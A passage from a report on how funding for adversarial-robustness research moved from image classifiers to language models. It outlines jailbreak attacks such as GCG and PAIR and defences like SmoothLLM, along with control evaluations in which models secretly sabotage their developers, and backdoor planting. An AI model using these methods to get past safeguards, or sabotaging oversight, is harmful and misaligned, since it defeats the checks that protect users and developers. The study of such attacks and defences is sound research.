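| UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | $114,000 | Not stated | January 2023 | Good Ventures |
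| Stanford | Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr | $100,000 | Not stated | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| Berkeley | Aditi Raghunathan | $87,829 | Not stated | August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |

The sixteen grants total $6.38 million, roughly a tenth of GARD's estimated cost but more than half of the $11.0 million in its three documented university awards. For an individual professor, the two sources were worth about the same. A three-year grant of $330,000 provides $110,000 a year, and Maryland's GARD award, split evenly among its six professors, would provide about $116,000 each. At the earlier estimate of $90,000 per student-year, either sum would pay for one doctoral student, with a little left over.

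Open Philanthropy backed researchers with strong records. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras wrote, with two others, the paper that gave adversarial training its standard form, and their grants make up 39% of the total. Wagner had helped break seven of nine defences in 2018. At least five of the grants were for "early-career" research, which fits the aim of influencing the field by supporting people who would stay in it.

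The timing was unlucky for university groups. Three-year grants awarded in August 2021, such as those held by Tsipras, Santurkar and Jia, would normally have run out around August 2024, three months after the last of GARD's documented university awards.

### The 2021 call for alignment research

Within months of the August 2021 grants, Open Philanthropy was inviting proposals for different work. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, with a deadline in January 2022, offered up to $1 million over at most two years. It named four research directions:

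- measuring and forecasting risks
- finding better ways for people to give AI systems feedback
- interpretability
- making AI truthful and honest

Adversarial robustness was not one of the four. Open Philanthropy was concerned about systems that "acquire undesirable objectives" and seek power. In one failure it described, *competent misgeneralization*, a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. A classifier fooled by a few altered pixels has the opposite problem, since it has the right task but loses the ability to do it.

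A robustness researcher could still have applied, perhaps under the first direction. But applicants had to explain how their results would help prevent the failures that worried Open Philanthropy, which promised to examine those explanations critically. It also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger language models. The call for applications came about ten months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT can't have prompted the change.

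The awards followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients and a total of $14,459,002, while Good Ventures' *Grants Database* gives $16,604,737. The reason is unclear, though Open Philanthropy sometimes revises a grant after making it, as it did with Raghunathan's in July 2023. Seven recipients worked on human feedback and seven on truthfulness. Only two were to measure risks, one of them at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, which also had a GARD award.

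Open Philanthropy funded Berkeley, Stanford and MIT again, but none of the researchers with robustness grants was among the recipients. It had found other people to do the new work.

Open Philanthropy also kept making robustness grants for a while. Xie's second grant came in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Its *Purdue University Language Model Research* describes another grant, which provided $170,000 for Xiangyu Zhang to make language models more robust against attacks.

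### What the 2025 call included and left out

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a much larger call, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which set out 21 research areas. The organisation planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with more available if the proposals were good. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million.

The first group of areas had the familiar name "adversarial machine learning", but the aim was now to "expose the vulnerabilities of an LLM" (large language model). None of the 21 summaries mentions image classifiers. Work on them could still get funding, because Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside its list, but work on the list had priority.

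Open Philanthropy had also changed its description of what counts as a failure. When it funded Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon, it defined adversarial examples as "inputs optimized to cause machine learning models to make mistakes". In 2025 it wanted inputs that make a model *competently* pursue a bad goal, and it excluded cases where the model merely hallucinates or makes a mistake. It expected mistakes to become rarer as developers made their models more capable. The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose mainly with larger networks and more training data, which gives this expectation some support, although progress was slow.

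Open Philanthropy also said it was "more interested in safety" than in security, the only one of the two that GARD had studied. It used "safety" to mean what goes wrong when nobody is trying to make the model misbehave, and "security" to mean whether an attacker can make it misbehave.

Five areas made up the adversarial group, and Open Philanthropy marked the first four as favourites:

- *Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment*: finding inputs, preferably ones that could arise by accident, that make an agent competently break its developers' rules.
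- *Control evaluations*: a red team plays AI models that are secretly trying to sabotage their developers, and a blue team tries to get useful work out of them or catch them in the act.
- *Backdoors*: planting hidden misbehaviour in a language model to test whether safety methods can find or remove it.
- *Alternatives to adversarial training*: new ways to prevent a model's worst behaviour.
- *Robust unlearning*: removing dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that someone with the model's weights can't recover it.

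The backdoor area overlaps with TrojAI, but its priorities are almost the reverse. Open Philanthropy saw value in TrojAI's main tasks, such as detecting backdoored models and removing backdoors, but gave them lower priority because they are so hard. It preferred methods that detect a triggering input while the model runs.

Some of the mathematics of image robustness survived in the search for alternatives to adversarial training. In *latent adversarial training*, the attacker alters the numbers inside the network instead of the input. Suppose *h* is the first part of the network, which turns a text *x*ᵢ into a list of internal numbers called activations, and *g* is the rest, which turns those into an answer. The trainer then solves

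$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\;y_i\big)$$

This is Mądry's formula with δᵢ moved from the input to the activations, and *y*ᵢ is now the answer the model should give. The method is attractive because nobody has to find the words that trigger the bad behaviour, but the limit ε is again a problem. Open Philanthropy pointed out that an input that causes rare and extreme misbehaviour may produce activations far from any seen in training, and so outside the limit. A larger ε would allow activations that no real text could produce. Open Philanthropy suggested replacing the fixed distance with a shape that follows how activations vary.

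Open Philanthropy still argued that researchers could prepare for more capable AI by studying the worst behaviour of present systems, but it now focused on language models instead of image classifiers. This makes the inference from present systems to future ones safer, because today's language models are much more like the systems it fears than image classifiers are.

The call's one clear attraction for universities was start-up money for professors opening a new laboratory. Single projects would typically last six months to two years, compared with three years for most of the robustness grants. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still supports technical research to make advanced AI "robust", among other aims, according to Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*.

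### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 the NSF announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for it.

NSF planned two rounds of $10 million each for its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023), with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Each round could fund up to five "foundation" projects of at most $800,000 over three years and up to four "synergy" projects of at most $1.5 million over four years. Funding all nine at the maximum would use the full $10 million.

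Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which the system would stay safe, and show how they would check. Synergy projects also had to include experiments on an actual system. The NSF wanted methods that hold up in extreme and unforeseen conditions and was willing to fund work on the internal logic of models. It would not accept proposals that made a system safer only by making it more accurate on standard tasks.

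It also excluded most of what GARD's teams did: "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". This was probably because the NSF already had a security programme, which had funded the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. GARD, in contrast, had excluded general robustness to noise, so a group that studied robustness to both attacks and bad weather would have had to divide its work between funders.

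The first round was slightly larger than planned. NSF announced $10.9 million, and ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, counted 11 projects, so the average award was about $990,000. At $90,000 per student-year, that pays for 11 student-years, or three students for most of a four-year project.

Two of the projects that ExecutiveGov describes are on *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error. The University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory took part in two of the 11 projects, according to *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023). One of these aimed to combine safety work done before a system enters service with adjustments made while it runs. The NSF said the programme also covered generative AI, but these examples are closer to robotics than to chatbots.

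The NSF has since archived the programme and lists no further deadline. It is unclear which projects won money in the second round. Some of the work continues. GrantEngine, a commercial grants database, lists a project on small self-driving cars that runs until July 2027, with up to $400,000 from the NSF and Open Philanthropy.

### Other funders

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, has offered safety researchers free time on its computing cluster. This helps university groups experiment on language models, which need far more computing than small image classifiers do, but it doesn't cover student stipends. In 2025, Open Philanthropy also pointed applicants to SafeBench, a CAIS competition. It is not established how much computing CAIS gave away in 2025 and 2026, or for what research.

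Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, held an open call on AI safety in 2025. According to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, the charity's AI Safety Science programme funded a researcher named Sun to defend computer-use agents from adversarial attacks. These agents look at a screen and operate the computer as a person would. An attacker might mislead one with an altered picture on a web page, so older research on image attacks could become useful again.

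The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had three schemes in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy. One gave grants for "systemic" AI safety, which concerns the society and infrastructure around AI as well as the models. Another paid bounties for new tests of AI models and for *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model work as an agent. The third was for working with academics. None was specifically for adversarial robustness, and their 2026 budgets are not established.

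### Robustness and language-model money by year

The table below sorts Open Philanthropy's grants and calls by their stated purpose, which may differ from what the researchers did with the money. The first column covers adversarial robustness or adversarial examples with no mention of language models. The second covers work the funder described as about language models, including Purdue's grant, which would also fit in the first. The third covers broader programmes that allowed language models but didn't require them.

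| Year | Adversarial robustness | Language models | Broader alignment or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.33 million (5 grants) | – | – |
| 2022 | $0.20 million (1 grant) | – | $14.5 million or $16.6 million (April awards) |
| 2023 | $0.11 million (1 grant) | – | $10.9 million (first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, mostly NSF money) |
| 2025 | – | About $40 million (planned) | – |
| No exact date | $4.73 million (9 grants) | $0.73 million (Purdue, and Northeastern's work on interpreting language models) | – |

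A dash means only that no dated grant is documented. Nearly three-quarters of the robustness money has no exact date, so the first column doesn't show how quickly that funding declined. Some grants may also be missing altogether, because the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that Coefficient Giving doesn't publish all its AI grants.

The difference in size is too large for these gaps to explain. The sixteen robustness grants total less than half of what Open Philanthropy awarded in April 2022 and about a sixth of what it planned to spend in 2025. Most of the change came from new funding for other subjects, because there was never much robustness funding to redirect.

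## What the funded university groups did next

Two of the university groups that GARD funded published work on language models while the programme was still running. Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland published in January 2023, and Somesh Jha of Wisconsin followed in October. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, which has no documented GARD award, also released a defence for language models that October.

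These six groups are a small sample chosen by hand. Maryland, Wisconsin, Georgia Tech and Johns Hopkins all had GARD money. MIT is included because the standard form of adversarial training was developed there, and Pennsylvania for comparison. All six are well known and kept publishing, so they show little about what happened to groups that shrank or closed, and they can't be used to estimate what share of robustness researchers changed subject. The evidence is good for Goldstein's group and for Pennsylvania, but for Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins and Maryland's Soheil Feizi it mostly covers the years before 2023.

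| Outcome | Documented cases |
|---|---|
| Moved to detecting generated text | Goldstein's group at Maryland (January 2023), Jha at Wisconsin (October 2023) |
| Moved to attacks on language models and defences against them | Goldstein's group (September 2023), Alexander Robey at Pennsylvania (October 2023) |
| Stayed with images | Intel's GARD team, Georgia Tech's partner (2024) |
| Left university for industry | A doctoral student of Aleksander Mądry's at MIT, who went to OpenAI |

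The sample has no documented case of a university group that kept working on images with money from a new funder. Given the gaps, this is weak evidence that no group did.

### Maryland

Goldstein's GARD project began with evasion and poisoning. In the University of Maryland's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award*, he gave examples such as clothing that hides its wearer from object detectors. His group's first documented paper on large language models aimed instead to recognise text that a model had written.

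Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hid a statistical signal in a model's output. A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, their program uses the preceding text to pick a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and makes those tokens somewhat more likely. A reader shouldn't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens and calculate

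$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

*T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G* is how many are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green. Without a watermark, about 100 tokens will be green by chance, and the denominator is about 7. The group's cut-off of *z* = 4 therefore requires at least 129 green tokens. In a test on about 500 passages of this length, the detector missed a moderately strong watermark 1.6% of the time and wrongly flagged no unmarked text.

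The group also attacked its own method, using a second language model to replace parts of the marked text. The detector's AUC, for which 1 is a perfect score, fell from 0.998 to 0.988 when the attacker could replace a tenth of the text and to 0.838 when it could replace half. The heavier attack also made the text much less fluent. The attacker did not know which tokens were green, so a stronger test was possible.

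Goldstein and Jonathan Katz, two of the six authors, had been on Maryland's original GARD team. The acknowledgements list Maryland's GARD award by number, along with funding from the Navy, the Air Force, the NSF, Open Philanthropy, Amazon and the bank Capital One. A watermark doesn't stop anyone from deceiving a model, so the work was not closely related to GARD's purpose. DARPA evidently gave the group some freedom, though the acknowledgements don't show how much of the work it paid for. Kirchenbauer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award in 2023 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

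The group returned to attacks that September with *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether defences developed for images would protect language models from jailbreaks. Several of the researchers had written the GARD papers on images. Ping-yeh Chiang had led the work on certified patch defences, and Avi Schwarzschild and Micah Goldblum, who had since moved to New York University, had led the poisoning benchmark.

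They also explained why they thought language models deserved attention. The test for image defences had been whether they withstood white-box attacks that changed each picture only slightly. They argued that this test had kept academics working on aspects of the problem that "have now outlived their usefulness". They thought the kinds of defence that fail it could still teach researchers something about language, but wrote that "we have nothing left to learn from studying them in the vision domain".

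That is the clearest account any of the six groups gave of what language models offered that images no longer did. The researchers discussed the science and did not mention grants. They were also arguing for the value of their new subject, and they did not claim that every question about image robustness was settled.

### Wisconsin, Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins and MIT

Jha's first documented paper on language models was also about watermarks. In *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) pointed out that earlier methods needed a secret key to detect the watermark. If a company keeps the key, outsiders have to trust the company about whether its model generated a text. If it publishes the key, anyone can add the watermark to text the model didn't generate.

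They solved this with a digital signature, which one key creates and another checks:

1. The model writes a short opening passage.
2. The company signs that passage with its private key, which produces a string of ones and zeros.
3. The model writes the next block of text, trying again until a fixed calculation on the block gives the first digit of the signature.
4. It does the same for each remaining digit.
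5. Anyone can recover the digits from the text and check them with the public key.

A signature has 768 digits, and each needs a block of about 10 tokens, so a complete watermark takes roughly 7,700 tokens, far more than most chatbot answers contain. The method comes from cryptography and draws little on research on image robustness.

Jha named GARD among his funders, along with the NSF, the Air Force and the Army. One of the NSF grants appears to be Wisconsin's share of the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. His co-authors worked at Berkeley, Virginia and Meta, so the paper doesn't show that his whole group had changed subject. In 2023, Wisconsin researchers also published their GARD-funded work on image classifiers that can abstain from classifying an input.

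At Georgia Tech, Polo Chau helped show in 2018 that an attacker could hide stop signs from an object detector. The university's share of the funding for its joint GARD project with Intel was $1.3 million. Georgia Tech described a plan to check whether a detector's output makes sense. For example, people shouldn't float in the air, an object shouldn't vanish between two frames of a video, and something labelled a bicycle should have a bicycle's parts. An attacker would have to satisfy all these checks at once. It is unclear what Chau's group did after GARD or where its students went.

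Intel's side of the project kept working on images. In 2024 Xu and colleagues published their nearly invisible physical attacks. They noted that Black Hat, a large security conference, had been reluctant to accept talks on attacking vision systems because industry cared little about such attacks. Xu's team argued for continuing the research because they thought industry was underestimating the danger, and they urged others to reconsider it. Jason Martin, who had led Intel's GARD project, had by then moved to HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems.

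René Vidal of Johns Hopkins also moved, and by 2024 he was a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. He had joined Feizi's separate DARPA project on tracing attacks to their source, which also included Najim Dehak and Jesus Villalba, according to the University of Maryland. It is unclear whether any of the four turned to language models.

There is no documented GARD payment to Mądry's group at MIT, but people who trained there took their knowledge of robustness to other institutions. Eric Wong wrote his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon on provable defences and was a postdoctoral researcher with Mądry from 2020 to 2022. He is now a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, where he works on securing large models. One of Mądry's doctoral students, who had also studied robustness, joined OpenAI to work on language models.

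### Alexander Robey's thesis

Hamed Hassani and George Pappas supervised Robey's doctorate at Pennsylvania from August 2018 to August 2024. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) divides his doctoral work into three parts. The first is about small adversarial changes to images. The second covers changes in data that arise without an attacker, such as new weather or medical scans from an unfamiliar hospital. The third is about jailbreaks.

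Robey was still publishing on adversarial training in June 2023. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argued that methods based on the usual min-max formula had not made models robust enough. These methods also suffer from *robust overfitting*, in which a model keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training pictures while getting worse at resisting them on new ones. The team's alternative avoided this in their tests.

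Less than four months later, on 5 October 2023, Robey released *SmoothLLM* (2023), a defence against jailbreaks. His team also kept working on images and was still revising the June paper in March 2024.

Robey's public explanation was about misuse. In an interview for *AI Can Write a Wedding Toast or Summarize a Paper* (Wojcik, 2023), he described ChatGPT as one of the most widespread AI technologies and asked what would happen if he told such a model to help him hurt people. In the DebugML blog post *SmoothLLM*, he and his co-authors added that research on jailbreaking was in its infancy and needed guidelines for what a good defence should do. These remarks explain why he thought jailbreaks mattered, but not why he left his earlier research problems. He thanks no funders in his thesis, so it is unclear who paid for the change.

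SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing from images to text, keeping its vote over noisy copies of the input. Robey designed it mainly against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of nonsense characters which, added to a forbidden request, makes a model comply. He noticed that replacing a random 10% of a string's characters cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

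The defender doesn't know whether a prompt contains such a string, or where, so SmoothLLM changes the whole prompt:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt.
2. Replace a small percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Give every copy to the model.
4. Check each answer for forbidden content and take a majority vote.
5. Return one of the answers on the winning side.

If each altered copy has a probability α of defeating the attack, the defence works with probability

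$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

This is the chance that at least half of the copies are safe. With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives a 99.4% chance of success and an α of 0.6 gives 83%. But voting magnifies whichever outcome is more likely, so an α of 0.3 gives only 15%, worse than using a single copy.

To calculate α, Robey assumed that an attack fails once a certain number of characters in the string have changed. His prompts for Meta's Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a hostile string of 95. Replacing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If changing any five would break the attack, most copies will be safe.

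This guarantee is much weaker than a certificate for an image classifier. The formula is correct, but it protects a model only if the assumption about fragility holds, and attackers are free to use strings that aren't fragile.

The GCG attack succeeded on 98% of forbidden requests to Vicuna, a small open chatbot, and on 51% of those to Llama 2. SmoothLLM cut both figures to below 1% with eight or more copies, and to about 14% and 3% with only two. Image smoothing needs hundreds or thousands of copies. But the random typos make the model less useful. Replacing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to about 70%.

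The blog post called SmoothLLM "a cheap defense for an expensive attack", because GCG needs about 256,000 queries to make one string. But a week after SmoothLLM appeared, Robey and others at Pennsylvania released a much cheaper attack called PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewording a forbidden request until another model complies. It takes about 34 seconds and costs three cents. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate against Vicuna and GPT-4, though it reduced it much more against GPT-3.5. PAIR writes ordinary sentences, which probably still work after a few typos more often than GCG's nonsense strings do.

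In September 2024 Robey became a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon under Zico Kolter, who had been on his thesis committee and had held one of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants. He also became a consultant to Gray Swan AI, a company that tests and secures AI models. His later work includes jailbreaking robots controlled by a language model, a return to the physical-world attacks that GARD addressed.

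### Which methods carried over

Min-max training, the strongest defence for images, did not carry over to language models in its original form. It needs new attacks at every training step, which is practical for images because each attack takes fewer than ten gradient calculations. Jain and colleagues reported that a GCG attack on a language model requires running the model thousands of times and can take hours to produce one string.

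As a substitute, they therefore mixed harmful requests written by people, paired with refusals, into the training data. Attacks still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. When they also trained the model away from harmful answers, it began repeating the same word in reply to almost everything. Jain and colleagues acknowledged that the model had never trained on the attack it faced, so their experiment is better evidence of how much compute min-max training needs than of whether it would work. Latent adversarial training, which Open Philanthropy wanted to fund in 2025, is one attempt to avoid needing so much compute.

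University researchers also couldn't retrain ChatGPT and could only send it prompts. Robey therefore required a defence to work without retraining and with any model, including those with secret weights. These requirements ruled out adversarial training and favoured methods that alter or inspect the prompt.

Defences that alter the input before it reaches the model had failed for images, as Athalye's team showed in 2018, but they did better with text. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the chatbot. The table shows how often three small chatbots gave a harmful answer.

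| Model | Plain request | Request with GCG string | Same, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca rarely refused anything, so the attack could add little. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless requests by roughly 10% to 15%.

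A second defence blocked prompts that a language model rated as too improbable, such as strings of nonsense. It caught almost every GCG attack but also blocked 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts.

Image researchers had also set a limit, ε, on the size of a change so that an altered picture would still look normal to a person. That limit no longer made sense for chatbots, because nobody inspects most prompts before a chatbot reads them, so an attacker has little reason to hide the changes. Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget instead. They also argued that testers should usually assume an attacker can't see every part of the defence, since companies keep their models secret. This assumption makes the test more realistic for a commercial chatbot but easier to pass.

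Researchers kept using adaptive attacks, but good ones became harder to design. Jain's team got past the paraphraser by finding a prompt that made it reproduce a hostile string exactly. They had less success against the filter for improbable text. When they searched for strings that were both effective and plausible, only about a fifth to a third got through the stricter version of the filter. Robey attacked SmoothLLM using gradients from a simplified copy, but the attack was no stronger than ordinary GCG.

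Either result could mean that the defence was strong or that the attack was poor. Nicholas Carlini warned about this problem in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, using an image defence from a leading security conference as an example. Its accuracy under attack fell to 5% after he changed one character in the test code. Image defences are easier to test than text defences, because the tester can follow the gradient and knows the right label for each picture. Carlini said he could judge an image defence in two days, but didn't think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. He accepted that text might be easier to defend, since it gives an attacker far fewer choices than a picture's pixels do, but he worried that nobody would be able to tell whether it was.

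JailbreakBench, which Robey helped create, was meant to make such tests comparable. It has a public leaderboard for jailbreaks, as RobustBench does for image attacks. The benchmark contains 100 harmful requests, plus 100 harmless ones on the same topics to test whether a defence refuses too much. It also publishes the attack prompts so that others can repeat the tests.

The hardest part was deciding what counts as a successful attack. Robey and his co-authors compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts before choosing one. A bad judge can distort results considerably. In some of the SmoothLLM experiments, heavier random changes to the prompt seemed to weaken the defence because the model replied that the prompt was meaningless and the judge counted that reply as a jailbreak.

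On Llama 2 protected by the filter for improbable text, GCG succeeded 1% of the time. The filter had looked hard to evade for about seven months when a new attack appeared on the leaderboard in April 2024. The attack started from a prompt written in ordinary language, added a short piece of text, changed that text at random, and kept the changes that made the model more likely to comply. It succeeded 73% of the time and needed an average of 25 queries.

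## How much of the shift funding explains

Groups at Maryland and Wisconsin published work on language models while DARPA was still paying them, so the end of GARD can't be the whole reason they changed subject, though it could be part of it. How much it contributed depends on what the same professors would have done if DARPA had renewed GARD for another four years. Losing money can change what a group studies or how many people it employs, and the two effects need different evidence.

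### What the dates rule out

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Deadline for Open Philanthropy's alignment call, which did not list adversarial robustness |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | Maryland's first documented paper on large language models |
| September–October 2023 | Maryland and Pennsylvania publish on jailbreaks, and Wisconsin's Somesh Jha on watermarks |
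| November 2023 | GARD's original 48 months end |
| February–May 2024 | GARD's three documented university awards end |
| About August 2024 | Open Philanthropy's three-year robustness grants from August 2021 run out |
| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy's new call concentrates on language models |

The timing of the documented papers fits a shift prompted by ChatGPT better than one caused by the end of GARD's funding. If the funding had been the cause, most groups should have moved in 2024, rather than starting in early 2023 regardless of who funded them. Robey released his jailbreak defence at the University of Pennsylvania, which has no documented GARD award, in the same month as Jha's paper.

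Professors plan ahead, though, and a group that wants a new grant by the end of 2023 needs early results months before. DARPA had announced GARD's length in 2019, so a move in January 2023 could be a response to funding that professors expected to end that November. Jha's case is evidence against this. Wisconsin also had an NSF award that began in October 2022, was due to run for two years and covered altered inputs of any kind, so he could have kept working on images for longer, and he didn't. But he is only one professor, and he may have been planning for the grant after that.

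Philanthropic money is more likely to have come first, since Open Philanthropy's alignment call predates ChatGPT by most of a year. But none of the researchers with its robustness grants received money from that call, and it made another robustness grant in January 2023. Professors may have learned from the call where future money would be, but it doesn't seem to have paid the existing robustness groups to move to alignment.

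### Five explanations and how to separate them

| Explanation | Order of events it predicts | Evidence that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The money ended | Each group moves around the time its own grant ends | Groups with later end dates move later |
| Image robustness had stalled | Image work slows before November 2022 | People leave for many subjects, not only language models |
| Language models offered new attacks and readers | Groups move from early 2023 | Unfunded groups, and groups abroad, move at the same time |
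| Companies hired the people | Departures come before the change of subject | Groups that lost nobody stay with images |
| Computing became too expensive | Groups move as leading models outgrow university budgets | Groups that receive more computing power choose different problems |

Funding is the most convincing explanation where no company will pay for the work. Musser and colleagues, reporting on a July 2022 workshop, argued that industry may underinvest in security and that publicly funded research could fill the gap. Intel's GARD team later complained that companies cared little about attacks on vision systems. When DARPA stopped funding research on those attacks, there were few other obvious funders, whereas a group studying chatbots could turn to philanthropists and technology companies.

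People in the field were also dissatisfied before ChatGPT existed. Participants at the same workshop said that research concentrated on adversarial examples and often assumed an attacker who could change individual pixels, which may be unrealistic. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tables of data, such as credit records. Output rose from 2018 to 2021, then stopped growing before ChatGPT was released and while GARD was still running. This is only indirect evidence that image research had stalled, because the review covered tabular data.

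Language models gave the field attacks by ordinary people, which it had lacked. According to Musser and colleagues, MITRE's collection of attacks on AI systems in September 2022 contained only one real-world case that matched a standard attack from the research literature, the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, users were working together on prompts that made it ignore its safety rules. Researchers who had spent years arguing that altered stop signs were a realistic threat now had an example of a threat that anyone could see.

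Publishing also became easier. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that every newly released model or interface gives researchers something new to attack, and that showing one new failure is often enough for a paper. A defence, by contrast, has to withstand many attackers and keep the model useful. The ease of publishing attacks would draw researchers to language models even without grants.

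Hiring is harder to judge because it could be a cause or a result of the shift. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many image defences, now works at Anthropic, and one of Aleksander Mądry's doctoral students went to OpenAI. Students who want such jobs have a reason to study language models, and professors, who need students, have a reason to follow them. But departures alone don't explain why Tom Goldstein and Jha, who stayed at their universities, also changed subject. Comparing records of students' first jobs with the dates of their papers would show whether the hiring came first.

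Computing costs probably affected which problems groups chose within the new subject, since attacking a leading language model is far cheaper than training one. Zhang makes the similar point that, in security generally, showing that a system can fail is often an academic problem, while making it robust can require changes to a working product. If cost were decisive, attacks should outnumber defences by much more for language models than they did for images.

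Attacks don't clearly outnumber defences by more in language model research than elsewhere in AI security. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 400 papers on attacking language models and more than 200 on defending them from 2023 to 2025, or about two to one. Zhang found an average ratio of 2.15 to one in 15 surveys across AI security. In the papers he traced to CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, attacks outnumbered defences by 4.64 to one. Academics already preferred attacks when models were small enough for them to train.

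### What the paper counts show

The totals are hard to interpret because all of AI research has been growing. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses a very broad definition of AI safety, reports that the number of safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023. Safety was still only about 2% of AI research.

The most useful yearly figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Its definition of safety is narrower, centred on advanced AI and systems that pursue the wrong goals.

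| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |

The share nearly tripled in 2024. Researchers submit papers to these conferences months in advance, so much of that work dates from 2023 and early 2024, after ChatGPT's release but before the last GARD awards had ended. Smaller counts also rose around then. TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language technology, had no papers on robustness and attacks in 2021 or 2022, six in 2023 and eight in 2026, according to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026).

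The LessWrong figures also limit how much of the shift philanthropy can explain. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers, about 5%. In 2026, only 150 of 954 papers had a confirmed link to any safety organisation or funder on the authors' list. The authors attribute most of the field's growth to researchers outside those groups. Their search misses some links, and the published figures don't show how many papers had DARPA or NSF money. Even so, safety funders paid directly for only a small part of the growth.

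These counts are weak evidence about research on image classifiers. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. But *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports almost the opposite trend, in which interpretability fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on robustness, defences, threats and limiting what models can do rose from 18% to 60%. The early years had so few papers that a different definition of safety can reverse the trend. The 60% figure also includes work on jailbreaks, so "robustness" can grow while research on images shrinks.

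Carlini's list of adversarial-example papers is a better guide to image research. It had more than 1,000 entries in November 2019 and 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. That is an average of about 180 new papers a month. A Waseda group then trained a program on the list to find later papers, and it found 2,806 in the following year, or about 240 a month. The methods differ, so the apparent rise may not be real, but research on adversarial examples clearly did not collapse after GARD.

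Some researchers still work on images. The Waseda list has 226 papers for August 2026. At least 35 of the titles name language models, jailbreaks or *prompt injections* (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and at least 20 are about purely visual systems such as object detectors and face recognition. The true counts may be higher, because many titles don't name the kind of model. The program behind the list was trained on older papers, so it may also favour older topics. One of the visual papers, on defending object detectors for aerial images, lists Polo Chau of Georgia Tech as an author, and his group had GARD funding.

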